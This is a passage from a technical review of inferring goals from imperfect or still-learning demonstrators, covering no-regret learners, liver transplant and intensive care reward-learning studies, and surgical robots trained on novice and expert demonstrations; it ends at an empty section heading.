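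Ramponi and colleagues' method found the right weights in a grid world even for learners that did not learn in this way. It also found a good reward for the hopping robot, but there it had an advantage over the earlier method. The researchers gave it two sensible components for the reward, the distance moved and the effort used, while the earlier method had to learn the reward with a neural network.

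Both methods assume that the learner understands the effects of their actions, but the trainee treating septic shock began with a false belief about which treatment works.

### What an observer can prove

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked in May 2026 what an observer can guarantee without knowing exactly how the person learns. They studied two kinds of learner, one of which they define by regret, the total reward a person has lost by not choosing the best action every time:

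$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\big)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward, $a^*$ is the best action and $a_t$ is what the learner did at step $t$. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. For example, a trainee who has made 10 equally serious mistakes after 100 patients, 20 after 400 and 40 after 1,600 is on course to be one, because the error rate falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5%.

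The other kind of learner always makes Boltzmann-rational choices, but bases them on estimated values that approach the true ones over time. However accurate the estimates become, this person still occasionally chooses worse actions.

The researchers measured the observer's error in three ways. The weakest measure is how much worse the inferred reward's top-ranked action is than the true best action. A stricter one is the difference between the probabilities of all the actions under the inferred and true rewards, assuming Boltzmann-rational choice. The strictest is the largest error in the value of any action.

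| What the observer wants to infer | No-regret learner | Learner approaching Boltzmann-rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The probabilities of all actions | Impossible to guarantee | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible to guarantee | Guaranteed |

*Whether the observer's average error must shrink as the learner makes more decisions*

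With a no-regret learner, the observer can find good actions by assuming that the learner's latest action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. The observer then always recommends the learner's previous action, so its total regret exceeds the learner's by at most 1. If the learner is a doctor, the observer is doing little more than copying the doctor's last decision.

A short example proves that nothing more is possible. Suppose a doctor gives antibiotic A to every patient from the first day. The doctor has no regret whether A is far better than the alternatives or all the antibiotics are equally good, so no number of records can distinguish the two cases. If the hospital runs out of A, the model has no basis for predicting whether B would be a fine substitute or a dangerous one. Guo and colleagues could infer more only because they knew the learner's rule and the learner had tried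 the alternatives.

A learner who is approaching Boltzmann-rational choice keeps trying everything, and how often they choose each action reflects its value. The observer counts the share of decisions $p_t(a)$ that went to each action and calculates

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \ln p_t(a')\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two options, this gives the same difference in value as the formula that failed on the trainee in septic shock. It works eventually because the early mistakes become a smaller and smaller share of the record. Suppose the trainee carries on giving the vasopressor to 80% of patients, so that the true difference in value is 1.39.

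| Patients treated so far | Share given the vasopressor | Inferred difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

*How the early mistakes fade in the invented example*

Few doctors will treat 1,000 such patients, so a long-run guarantee doesn't help much here. The error bound also grows as the rarest action becomes rarer, and the observer has to know $\beta$. It would also be odd to assume that a competent doctor occasionally gives a drug they know to be harmful. If the doctor never does, the observer again can learn nothing from the records about how harmful it is.

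The conjectures in the table are about specific error bounds. At least for one-off decisions, the errors on those measures should shrink too. For example, if every estimated value is within 0.1 of the true value, the action that looks best can be at most 0.2 worse than the best action.

### Doctors who are all imperfect

A developer could avoid modelling the learning process by stating how far from optimal each doctor might be. Economists have used a similar idea to study auctions. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) inferred how much bidders valued search advertising by assuming only that they learned with little regret. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) implements this by trying every value from 1 to 60 and choosing the one that minimises the bidder's regret. But if this rule were applied to a trainee, it would choose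 whichever goal made the trainee's mistakes seem smallest.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) keeps every combination of value and regret that fits the bids, because the same bids could come from someone who values the item a little and bids well or from someone who values it a lot and bids badly.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take a similar approach to sequences of decisions by several people, none of whom has to be optimal. The developer gives each demonstrator $k$ a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward they lose compared with the best policy. The feasible reward set contains every reward function that respects all the limits:

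$$\mathcal{R} = \Big\{\, r : \max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k \,\Big\}$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the total reward, according to $r$, that policy $\pi$ can expect. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues proved that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if nobody is near-optimal, provided that the demonstrators' strengths cover enough situations between them.

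In one test, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal route fell short when they scored it with the inferred reward. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method favours whatever most demonstrators do, and most ignored any given portal. The same might be true of doctors who each know one uncommon treatment.

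They also trained a small language model on answers from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while the standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The limits are hard to choose. Suppose the right drug is worth 0.5 points more than the wrong one. An experienced doctor who gives it to 90% of patients loses 0.05 points per patient, and a trainee who gives it to 20% loses 0.4. If the developer sets the limits at those losses, the feasible set contains every difference in value from −0.06 to 0.5, including the true one. If the developer overestimates the trainee and sets the trainee's limit at 0.1, the set stops at 0.125 and excludes the true difference. To set the limit correctly, the developer has to know how much reward the trainee loses, which depends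 on the reward function the developer is trying to infer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not have these limits in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them.

Even with the right limits, the developer has to pick one reward from the set, which always includes the useless one that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a baseline policy known to be much worse, and suggest random choice if there is no natural baseline. With one experienced doctor and one trainee, the doctors give the right drug 55% of the time on average, and the rule gives a reward difference of 0.5, which is correct. Adding a second trainee like the first lowers the average to 43%, and the rule gives −0.06, which favours the wrong drug. Random choice is a bad baseline here because it does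 better than the trainees, but a developer who doesn't know which drug is right can't tell that it does.

### Clinicians who stop improving

Apart from Kim and colleagues' approach, these methods mostly rely on the learner eventually becoming good, or at least changing in ways that point towards the goal. But doctors don't always improve. Prostate surgeons without fellowship training did not get better at preventing recurrence, and residents in every year of training made the same kidney-dosing errors.

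The two methods that follow a learner's progress give opposite results for a doctor who has stopped changing. In Jacq and colleagues' formula, the two policies are then the same, so the divergence is zero and the reward reduces to $\ln \pi(a \mid s)/\beta$. Whatever the doctor does most often gets the highest reward, so the formula treats every habit as a goal. In Ramponi and colleagues' method, the steps to explain are all zero, so the best-fitting weights are zero too, which would mean the doctor has no goals.

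Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantees no longer apply either. Suppose a trainee levels off at giving the right treatment to 40% of patients, like the trainees in the night-time example. The average regret never approaches zero, and copying the latest decision stays wrong 60% of the time. Counting decisions gives a difference in value of −0.41, a mild preference for the wrong treatment, and more records only make that estimate more precise. The model has accurately inferred the trainee's mistaken belief about the treatments.

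One reason doctors may stop improving is that they don't find out how their patients fared. Giles and Chan's simulated learners see the reward after every attempt, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume the learner sees it. But prostate cancer may recur years after surgery, when the patient may be seeing another doctor. If the surgeon doesn't hear about the recurrence and doesn't change technique, a model that assumes the surgeon knew would infer that the surgeon doesn't mind recurrences.

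A change in a trainee's choices can mislead in the same way. A trainee might switch drugs because an attending told them to, a guideline changed, or the pharmacy ran out, but Giles and Chan's method would treat the switch as a reaction to the last patient's result.

A developer could try to infer doctors' beliefs as well as their goals, as some of the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey do. But a trainee who thinks vasopressors don't work can leave the same records as one who knows they work but dislikes the side effects. Asking trainees for their reasons would probably distinguish the two cases faster than collecting more decisions.

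The shifted dates in MIMIC-IV, a public hospital dataset, hide the order in which a doctor saw patients, so researchers can't use the dataset with any method that depends on how a doctor changed from one patient to the next.

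## What has reward learning found in intensive care and transplant records?

Researchers have inferred clinicians' goals from records of liver transplants and intensive care. The priorities inferred from the transplant records shifted over two decades, roughly in step with national policy. The intensive care studies identified unusual treatment and predicted clinicians' decisions fairly well, but they didn't show that patients would do better. The three main studies had no data on how experienced the clinicians were.

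### Who receives a liver

When a donor liver becomes available, someone has to choose which waiting patient receives it. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) treats this as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a person repeatedly chooses among options, knows something about each one, and sees only the result of the option they chose. The decision-maker starts out unsure which patients benefit most and learns from each transplant. The researchers see only the choices and try to infer how the decision-maker's beliefs changed.

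In their model, the benefit of a transplant is a weighted sum of features, such as the patient's age, and the decision-maker is learning the weights. For a single feature, let $\mu_t$ be the decision-maker's best guess at its weight and $v_t$ their uncertainty. Each transplant changes both:

$$\frac{1}{v_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{v_t} + \frac{x_t^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = v_{t+1}\left(\frac{\mu_t}{v_t} + \frac{r_t\,x_t}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

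Here $x_t$ is the recipient's value for the feature, $r_t$ is how good the result seemed, and $\sigma^2$ is how much results vary by chance. Suppose the guess starts at 0, with $v_t$ and $\sigma^2$ both equal to 1. If a recipient with $x_t = 1$ has a result worth 1, the guess rises to 0.5. A second identical result raises it only to 0.67, because the decision-maker is now more certain.

Nobody recorded how good each result seemed to the decision-maker, so the method has to infer $r_t$ as well. It starts with estimates of the true weights and the starting beliefs, samples results and beliefs that would explain the choices, and uses those samples to improve the estimates. A second version drops the learning rule and assumes only that beliefs change gradually. The analysis of real transplants used this second version, so its findings describe how priorities changed but not what caused the change.

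One study used records from the American transplant network. It excluded patients who never had a transplant, patients who were under 18 or had a donor under 18, and incomplete records. This left 31,059 transplants, from which it sampled 2,500. For each one, the model compared the recipient with two other patients on the waiting list at the time, using eight features. People who died while waiting were presumably missing from these comparisons, which could hide how doctors weighed the most urgent cases.

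Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, were among the least important features in 2000. Both became much more important during the 2000s, less important towards the end of the decade, and more important again from 2015.

This pattern matches the history of the MELD severity score, which was introduced in 2002 and gives its largest weights to INR and creatinine. Doctors later made more use of exception points, which gave priority to patients with conditions the score misses, such as liver cancer. A cap on those points followed in 2015. The method was not given these dates, so the match is good evidence that it detected real changes. Bilirubin, a pigment that the liver normally clears, is also part of MELD but did not become more important until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest this is because it has a smaller weight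 in the score.

They also warn against running the method and then looking for events to explain whatever trends appear. Auditors should know beforehand which policy change they want to test. The 2002 change meets this standard better than the later ones, which are easier to explain after the fact.

The model also treats everyone who allocated livers as a single decision-maker. If surgeons who ignored INR retired and newcomers who valued it replaced them, the curve would look the same as if every surgeon had changed their mind. The rise after 2002 may reflect people following a new rule rather than learning from patients. Because the researchers left out patients' survival, the results can't show whether allocation improved.

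### Tests on simulated decision-makers

Nobody knows the true beliefs behind the real transplants, so Hüyük and colleagues checked the method's accuracy on simulated decision-makers. Each one allocated 500 livers, choosing for each liver between two patients whose features came from the real data.

| Simulated decision-maker | Standard method | Standard method on five separate periods | New method with learning rule | New method with gradual change |
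|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Learns from each result | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Changes suddenly halfway | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Improves steadily | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Improves, then gets worse | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

*Average error in the estimated beliefs (lower is better)*

The new methods did best overall, although their advantage in the last two rows is small. Dividing the records into five periods and inferring a reward for each did worse than ignoring the changes. Each period had only a fifth of the data, and the method didn't carry anything over from one period to the next. Dividing the records did help in a separate test with two large, sudden changes of policy.

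A method that assumed later decisions were better than earlier ones, and so earned more reward, failed. Its error in estimating the true weights was above 1.4, compared with 0.48 for giving every feature the same weight. Rewards also depend on which patients arrive, so a surgeon whose patients get sicker over the years may have worse results while making better decisions. Anyone who ranks a doctor's records by date would run into the same problem.

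The new method, which models the learning process, could often recover the true weights from a learner who had not yet mastered them. But it was only slightly more accurate than the standard method for the decision-maker who improved and then got worse, with an error of 0.246 compared with 0.251.

### Removing unusual treatment

In intensive care, researchers have used inferred rewards to look for poor decisions. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, used MIMIC-IV records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They sorted patients' conditions into 200 groups, called states, and then followed four steps:

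1. Infer a reward for each state from all the records.
2. For each recorded decision, calculate the expected reward of the patient's next state and compare it with that of the best action according to the inferred reward.
3. Average this shortfall over the patient's course of treatment and remove the worst half of the courses.
4. Infer the reward again from the courses that remain.

The score for a course with $n$ decisions is

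$$C = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} e^{\,r_{\text{sel}}(t) - r_{\text{opt}}(t)}\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(r_{\text{opt}}(t) - r_{\text{sel}}(t)\big)\right)$$

where $r_{\text{sel}}$ is the expected reward of the action the clinician chose and $r_{\text{opt}}$ is that of the best action. A course with no shortfall scores 1, and one with an average shortfall of 0.1 scores 0.90. Averaging can hide a single disastrous decision. A shortfall of 0.5 on one decision in 50 gives the same score as a trivial shortfall of 0.01 on every decision.

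The score also covers only the next step, so it may give too little credit to treatments that take longer to work. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) uses records of 47,144 intensive care stays to show the danger of short-term goals. A policy trained only to reduce pain favoured actions associated with more deaths up to 30 days after discharge. When the reward also included survival, the policy was associated with fewer deaths.

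Pruning courses changed the inferred rewards in both groups of patients. With low blood pressure, most states whose rewards changed gained value. With sepsis, the changes were spread more evenly across the states, and the rewards before and after pruning differed a lot each time the researchers repeated the analysis. After pruning, the 25 states with the highest rewards in the sepsis group all described patients breathing pure oxygen, which doctors normally reserve for severely ill patients. The states with the lowest rewards had nearly the same oxygen levels, so this could be a fault in the data, but it is a reason to doubt that the reward reflects what clinicians wanted.

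### Differences between groups of patients

Bovenzi and colleagues removed courses at similar rates from nearly all groups of patients. They then measured how much reward each patient lost because the actual treatment differed from what the second model recommended. Among patients with low blood pressure, the average loss was greater for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.026), and greater for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than for those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. Single patients lost more than married, divorced or widowed ones. The researchers found no significant differences among patients with sepsis. The paper's introduction reports the unequal losses among patients with sepsis, but its detailed results and discussion report them among patients with low blood pressure.

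They suggest that sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, which leave less room for bias. This is plausible, and the method could help find groups whose care deserves a closer look. But the gap between Black and White patients was 0.0098 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only 349 of the patients with low blood pressure were Black. The groups may also have differed in ways the records don't show, such as how long patients had been ill before reaching hospital.

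Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, propose a more direct comparison for sepsis. They train a model on the treatment of one group, such as men, then apply it to women and compare its choices with the treatment the women received. A hospital that knew who made each decision could compare trainees and attendings the same way, by training a model on the attendings' decisions and applying it to the trainees' patients. Unrecorded differences between the patients could still be mistaken for differences in care.

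### When agreement defines quality

The pruning method treats a decision as poor if it differs from what the inferred reward favours, and that reward comes from what most clinicians did. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) criticises this kind of research for treating a clinician's departure from the consensus as evidence of error. The clinician may instead have known something the others missed.

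The night-time example, where only 47.5% of the records show the right treatment, illustrates how much harm this could do. If each patient's course contains just one decision, the first round infers a slight preference for the wrong treatment, so every correct decision looks like a mistake. Removing the worst half of the records then discards all the correct decisions, including 90% of the experienced doctors' records. Every remaining record shows the wrong treatment, so the second round infers a strong preference for it.

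For the common condition, where 76% of the recorded decisions are correct, the same pruning leaves only correct decisions. Pruning acts much like lowering a cloned model's temperature, because both strengthen whichever decision is most common in the records.

Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first model could lead them to remove good decisions. They suggest repeating the first step from different random starting points and removing fewer courses at a time. This would help if the first result was wrong by chance, but not if most clinicians share the same mistake, because every starting point would lead to the same consensus.

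Their main checks can't answer the question either, because they use the inferred reward. For example, patients whose courses scored badly tended to end up in states with lower inferred rewards. Death in hospital is an independent check, and patients whose courses the method removed were not significantly more or less likely to die (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). If about 10% of the patients with low blood pressure died, this comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 2.5 percentage points or more. A smaller benefit is possible, but there is no evidence yet that the removed courses were worse for patients.

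The researchers list experience as one reason clinicians treat patients differently, but they had no data on it. The removed courses could therefore have come from novices, excellent doctors, or anyone with unusual patients. A hospital could find out fairly easily by running the method on its own records and matching the removed courses to its staff files.

### Goals that change during an illness

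A doctor treating sepsis may first want to stop the infection and later, if the patient goes into shock, to keep the blood pressure up. A model that assumes one fixed goal would infer a blend of the two. Yang, Gao and Chi (2023), in *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*, developed a method called THEMES that lets the goal change during a patient's stay. It repeats three steps:

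1. Divide each patient's record into stages in which the measurements follow a similar pattern. The method discourages a change of stage between neighbouring measurements, but less so after a long gap, because a patient's condition can change more in six hours than in six minutes.
2. Group the stages by how clinicians treated the patient, and learn a policy for each group.
3. Infer a reward from which policies clinicians used in which stages, and use it to adjust where the stages begin and end.

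In the second step, the probability that stage $i$ belongs to group $g$ is

$$u_{ig} = \frac{\nu_g \prod_t \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_{g'} \nu_{g'} \prod_t \pi_{g'}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\nu_g$ is the share of stages in that group and $\pi_g$ is its policy. Suppose one policy gives antibiotics 90% of the time in a certain situation, another gives them 30% of the time, and the two groups are equally common. If a clinician gave antibiotics both times the situation arose, the stage has a 90% probability of belonging to the first group.

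Yang and colleagues started with 52,919 hospital visits by patients with a suspected infection but trained on only 195. To find good treatment, they built 100 models that predicted septic shock from measurements taken before treatment. They then chose patients for whom more than 80 of the models predicted shock but who never developed it, presumably because the treatment had worked. This is a clever way to judge treatment without relying on consensus. But the 100 models learned from the same hospital's data and could share false alarms, so some of the 195 patients may never have been heading for shock.

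The model then predicted only whether clinicians gave antibiotics, and THEMES had an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.872 for the best competing method and 0.817 for a method that assumed one fixed goal. Without the feedback in the third step, it still scored 0.904, so by this measure nearly all the benefit came from the first two steps. Behavioural cloning scored only 0.537, barely better than guessing. This is surprising because cloning trains directly for this task, and it suggests that 195 patients were too few for the network the researchers used.

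A method that had learned from patient outcomes scored 0.552, but the test was unfair to it because it rewarded only agreement with clinicians.

THEMES follows the stages of an illness, not the stages of a doctor's career. Several doctors may treat the same patient, and treatment could change when the day team takes over because its habits differ from the night team's. THEMES could then misclassify the handover as a new stage with a new goal.

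### Students who are still learning

The best test of this approach on people who were still learning comes from a university probability course. Islam, Debnath and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards*, studied 244 students who used a tutoring program over five semesters. For each of 10 problems, students chose whether to solve it alone, work through it with the program or read a worked solution. The researchers adapted THEMES to predict these choices and gave more weight to students who had learned more. They calculated each student's learning gain as

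$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{\sqrt{1 - \text{pre}}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha z}}$$

where "pre" and "post" are test scores between 0 and 1 before and after the training, $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the gain is above average, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the gain affects the weight $w$. If $\alpha = 1$, a student one standard deviation above the average counts 2.7 times as much as one who is the same distance below it.

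| Students in the training data | Equal weights | Weighted by learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strong learners only | 0.803 | 0.813 |
| All students | 0.769 | 0.827 |

*AUC for predicting the choices of students in a later semester*

Adding the weaker learners made predictions worse when all learners were weighted equally, but better when the weights reflected learning. This supports keeping weaker demonstrations and reducing their influence. The evidence is limited, because there were only four test periods and the results varied between them by more than most of the differences in the table. Weighting also made no difference to a simpler method that assumed one fixed goal.

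This formula would be a poor choice for doctors because it measures improvement rather than skill. A student whose score rises from 0.30 to 0.60 has a gain of 0.36, while one who scores 0.95 both times has a gain of zero. The formula would give a fast-improving intern more weight than an excellent attending with little left to learn.

Predicting students' choices also doesn't show whether those choices help them learn. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, tested this in a classroom, using a simpler policy learned from student demonstrations. The program let students choose how to approach each problem and stepped in only when their choice differed from the policy's. These students did better on the final test than students whose program offered the same formats but didn't adapt to the student. The clinical studies include no equivalent test with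 patients.

### Other ways to judge clinicians' decisions

Researchers have recently looked for measures of clinical quality that don't depend on what most clinicians do. *Smart Imitator* uses a rule based on clinical guidance to flag decisions that did immediate harm when a better option was evident. It learns a bad policy from the flagged decisions and a good one from the rest, then creates a middling policy by choosing between the two at random. From these, it infers a reward that ranks the good policy first and the bad one last. On 19,711 courses of sepsis treatment, the estimated death rate was 19.6% lower than with the best competing method.

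Such a rule could catch a mistake that most clinicians make if the harm appears quickly. It would miss delayed harm and could count a decline that would have happened anyway as a doctor's mistake. The lower death rate is an estimate from old records, not the result of a trial. Zhao argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the stronger the evidence for it should be. An estimate like this might justify further research but not a system that sets drug doses.

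Islam's dissertation instead starts with a rating for each whole course of treatment and divides the credit among the individual decisions. It gives extra weight to decisions on which experts and non-experts differ most, which could help find the single disastrous decision that averaging hides. This method outperformed the earlier ones on three sets of health records. However, if the ratings depend on patient outcomes, case mix could distort them.

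Some records don't contain the clinicians' decisions. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) studies children connected to a machine that adds oxygen to their blood. The researchers had to infer what clinicians did from changes in the measurements. If the oxygen level in a child's blood doubled, for example, they assumed that a clinician had acted to raise it. This method would count a spontaneous recovery as a decision and miss any adjustment that had no effect. A novice's failed attempts would be missing from the training data, so a model could not learn to avoid them.

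*Learning from Disagreement* proposes learning from cases where clinicians override an AI system's recommendation. An override is more informative than an ordinary order because it shows that the clinician considered the recommendation and rejected it. But a new trainee may override good advice, so developers would still need to estimate each clinician's skill.

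## What do surgical robots learn from unskilled demonstrations?

A robot that copies an unskilled operator learns the operator's hesitations and missed grasps. It may also learn to recover from a missed grasp, which smooth expert demonstrations rarely show. In the best-known experiment, a robot clipped and cut the tubes of eight pig gallbladders without help after learning from two people who weren't clinicians. Researchers have studied demonstrations from more and less experienced people in simulated surgery, but apparently haven't compared them on a physical surgical robot.

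### How errors build up

A model that suggests the wrong drug for one patient is no more likely to be wrong about the next, but a surgical robot's errors compound, because each one takes it further from the positions in its training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard limit on how much this can cost. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the clone departs from the demonstrator's action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator met, then

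$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat{\pi}$ is the clone's policy and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's.

The square comes from adding up the wrong steps that could follow a first error. The chance that the first error falls on any particular step is at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case the robot never recovers, so an error on the first step makes all $T$ steps wrong, an error on the second makes $T-1$ wrong, and so on. The total is at most about $\epsilon T^2/2$, which is within the limit. With an error rate of 0.1%, a robot whose errors didn't affect later steps would average 0.1 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 0.2 in a task of 200. If it never recovered from an error, the averages would be 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length of the task would nearly quadruple the number of wrong steps.

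Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, saw errors build up on a real robot. In 20 attempts to stitch a silicone pad, their model, GR00T-H, picked up the needle and passed it between the instruments every time, pushed it through the pad 12 times, and finished the knot five times. The three models they compared it with never finished. On pork belly, they divided a suture into 29 steps and tested each separately, and GR00T-H succeeded 64% of the time on average. If failures were independent and the robot could never retry, the success rates reported for just 18 of the steps would imply fewer than one complete suture in 5,000 attempts.

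The cost grows more slowly if somebody can show the robot how to recover. Ross and colleagues proved that

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the robot itself gets into, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action adds to the cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. After a missed grasp, $u$ may be only a few steps. After a cut through the wrong duct it is large, because nobody can undo the cut. The demonstrator's skill affects both terms, since a novice has a higher cost to begin with and may take longer to recover.

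To get a low error rate in the robot's own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

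The method was tested on two video games and on handwriting recognition. Surgery is harder because a partly trained robot could make mistakes on tissue, and a surgeon must then specify the correct movement for instruments that the surgeon isn't holding.

### Learning the slip and the recovery

When a novice misses a grasp and tries again, the recording contains both the miss and the recovery. A model trained to imitate the recording learns both. Experts seldom miss, so a model trained on their recordings has few examples of how to recover from its own misses.

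In an invented example of how these effects can trade off, an operation has 17 steps, the robot can miss once on each step, and the operation fails if the robot doesn't recover from a miss.

| Demonstrations | Chance of a miss | Chance of recovering | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 90% | 71% |
| Expert | 5% | 30% | 55% |
| Expert, plus staged recoveries | 5% | 90% | 92% |

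*Completion of a 17-step operation, with invented rates*

The robot trained on the novice's demonstrations finishes more often than the one trained on the expert's, although it misses four times as often and would be slower and rougher on the tissue. With other numbers, the expert-trained robot would finish more often. Staged recoveries avoid the choice between novice and expert demonstrations. The demonstrator puts the instruments in a bad position before starting to record, so the model is trained on the recovery without the mistake that would normally lead to it.

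### The gallbladder robot

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used staged recoveries to train a robot for part of a gallbladder removal. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on each of the two tubes attached to it (normally a duct and an artery), and cuts each tube between the clips. It succeeded without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested, none of which had appeared in training. However, that result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%, and the organs were on a bench, where they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

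*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which contains about 18,300 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, or roughly 20 hours of recordings. Two research assistants who were not clinicians performed all the demonstrations, after a surgical resident with extensive expertise in the operation trained them. One of the two performed 94% of them.

Surgical experience is usually counted in past cases, and by that measure the two demonstrators had none. But they had a lot of practice at the 17 narrow tasks they demonstrated. The busier one performed each task more than 700 times on average, not counting recoveries. Hansen and colleagues also showed the demonstrators where to start and finish, left out the roughly 10% of organs with unusual anatomy, and checked that each recording showed a complete and correct task. The result is good evidence that demonstrators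 don't need to be surgeons, but weak evidence about clumsy demonstrations, because the researchers took these steps to avoid them.

About 28% of the demonstrations for *SRT-H* (2025) were recoveries. According to the project page, the collectors deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to correct the error. The system has an upper level that monitors the operation and outputs an instruction in words, such as to move the left gripper closer, along with a flag for whether this is a correction. A lower level turns the instruction into movement. During training, the flag was on for recovery demonstrations and off for the rest, so the model could distinguish the two kinds of behaviour. The team also refined the upper level with a version of DAgger.

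The robot needed these corrections. In the project's videos, the clip applier overshoots its target and, in another case, reaches for both tubes at once before the upper level redirects it. However, collectors can stage only the mistakes they think of, and a novice might make others.

The data could also show whether the collectors improved. Each recording's folder name gives the time it began, so a researcher could plot a learning curve or train one robot on the early demonstrations and another on the late ones. The comparison would have to account for changes the team made to the cameras' positions and one of the tasks while recording on the first few organs.

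### What datasets record about the operator

JIGSAWS, the usual source of surgical demonstrations with skill labels, is much older and smaller. It dates from 2014 and contains 103 recordings, about three hours in total, of eight surgeons using a da Vinci surgical robot to suture, tie knots and pass needles on a training model. According to *Automatic alignment of surgical videos using kinematic data* (2019), the two surgeons labeled experts reported more than 100 hours of training on the robot, the two intermediates reported 10 to 100 hours, and the four novices reported less than 10. The labels reflect only time on the robot, so a surgeon with a thousand open operations and five hours on the robot would count as a novice.

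JIGSAWS also has a more direct measure of skill, a score from 6 to 30 that an experienced surgeon gave each recording. *Deep Learning with Convolutional Neural Network for Objective Skill Evaluation* (2018) converted these scores into the same three levels, with cut-offs of 15 and 20 for knot tying and needle passing, and 19 and 24 for suturing. It used the hours and the scores as two separate sets of labels.

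The two labels will sometimes disagree, because every recording by one surgeon has the same hours-based label while the score can change with each attempt. If a surgeon scored 14, 16, 18, 19 and 21 on five attempts at knot tying, they would be labelled a novice once, an intermediate three times and an expert once under the score cut-offs. How often the labels agree also depends on where researchers set those cut-offs. Because there are only two experts, an apparent effect of expertise could come from their individual habits.

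Newer datasets are far larger but usually less precise about who was operating. Open-H-Embodiment, which Nelson and colleagues released in 2026, has 780 hours of recordings from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. It consists of 119 smaller datasets, each with a description that includes the operator's skill level, such as "expert surgeon" or "machine-learning researcher". This is better than MIMIC-IV, which gives no job titles. But one label for a whole dataset can't distinguish between the surgeons in it, or between a surgeon's tenth case and their three-hundredth. An earlier collection, *A surgical dataset from the da Vinci Research Kit for task automation* (2021), was more detailed. Participants reported their medical background and previous use of the robot, and each exercise was scored for time and errors.

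Nelson and colleagues didn't weight GR00T-H's training data by skill. They used 601 hours of surgical recordings, about 489 of them from operations on patients with a single model of robot. They limited that source to 20% of the training steps so that it wouldn't dominate, which may be sensible for teaching a robot to handle many machines and tasks. As a result, an hour of the other recordings, mostly from benchtop models and animal tissue, counted about 17 times as much as an hour of these operations on patients.

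Researchers are also collecting demonstrations without a robot. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) attached small sensors to surgeons' ordinary keyhole instruments, trained a robot on the recordings, and tested the robot on keyhole appendix removal in a living body. *SurgVIL* (2026) trains robots on open-source videos of surgery. Both approaches could add many more operations to the training data, including those by trainees, which would make it more useful to record who was operating.

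### Novice and expert demonstrations compared

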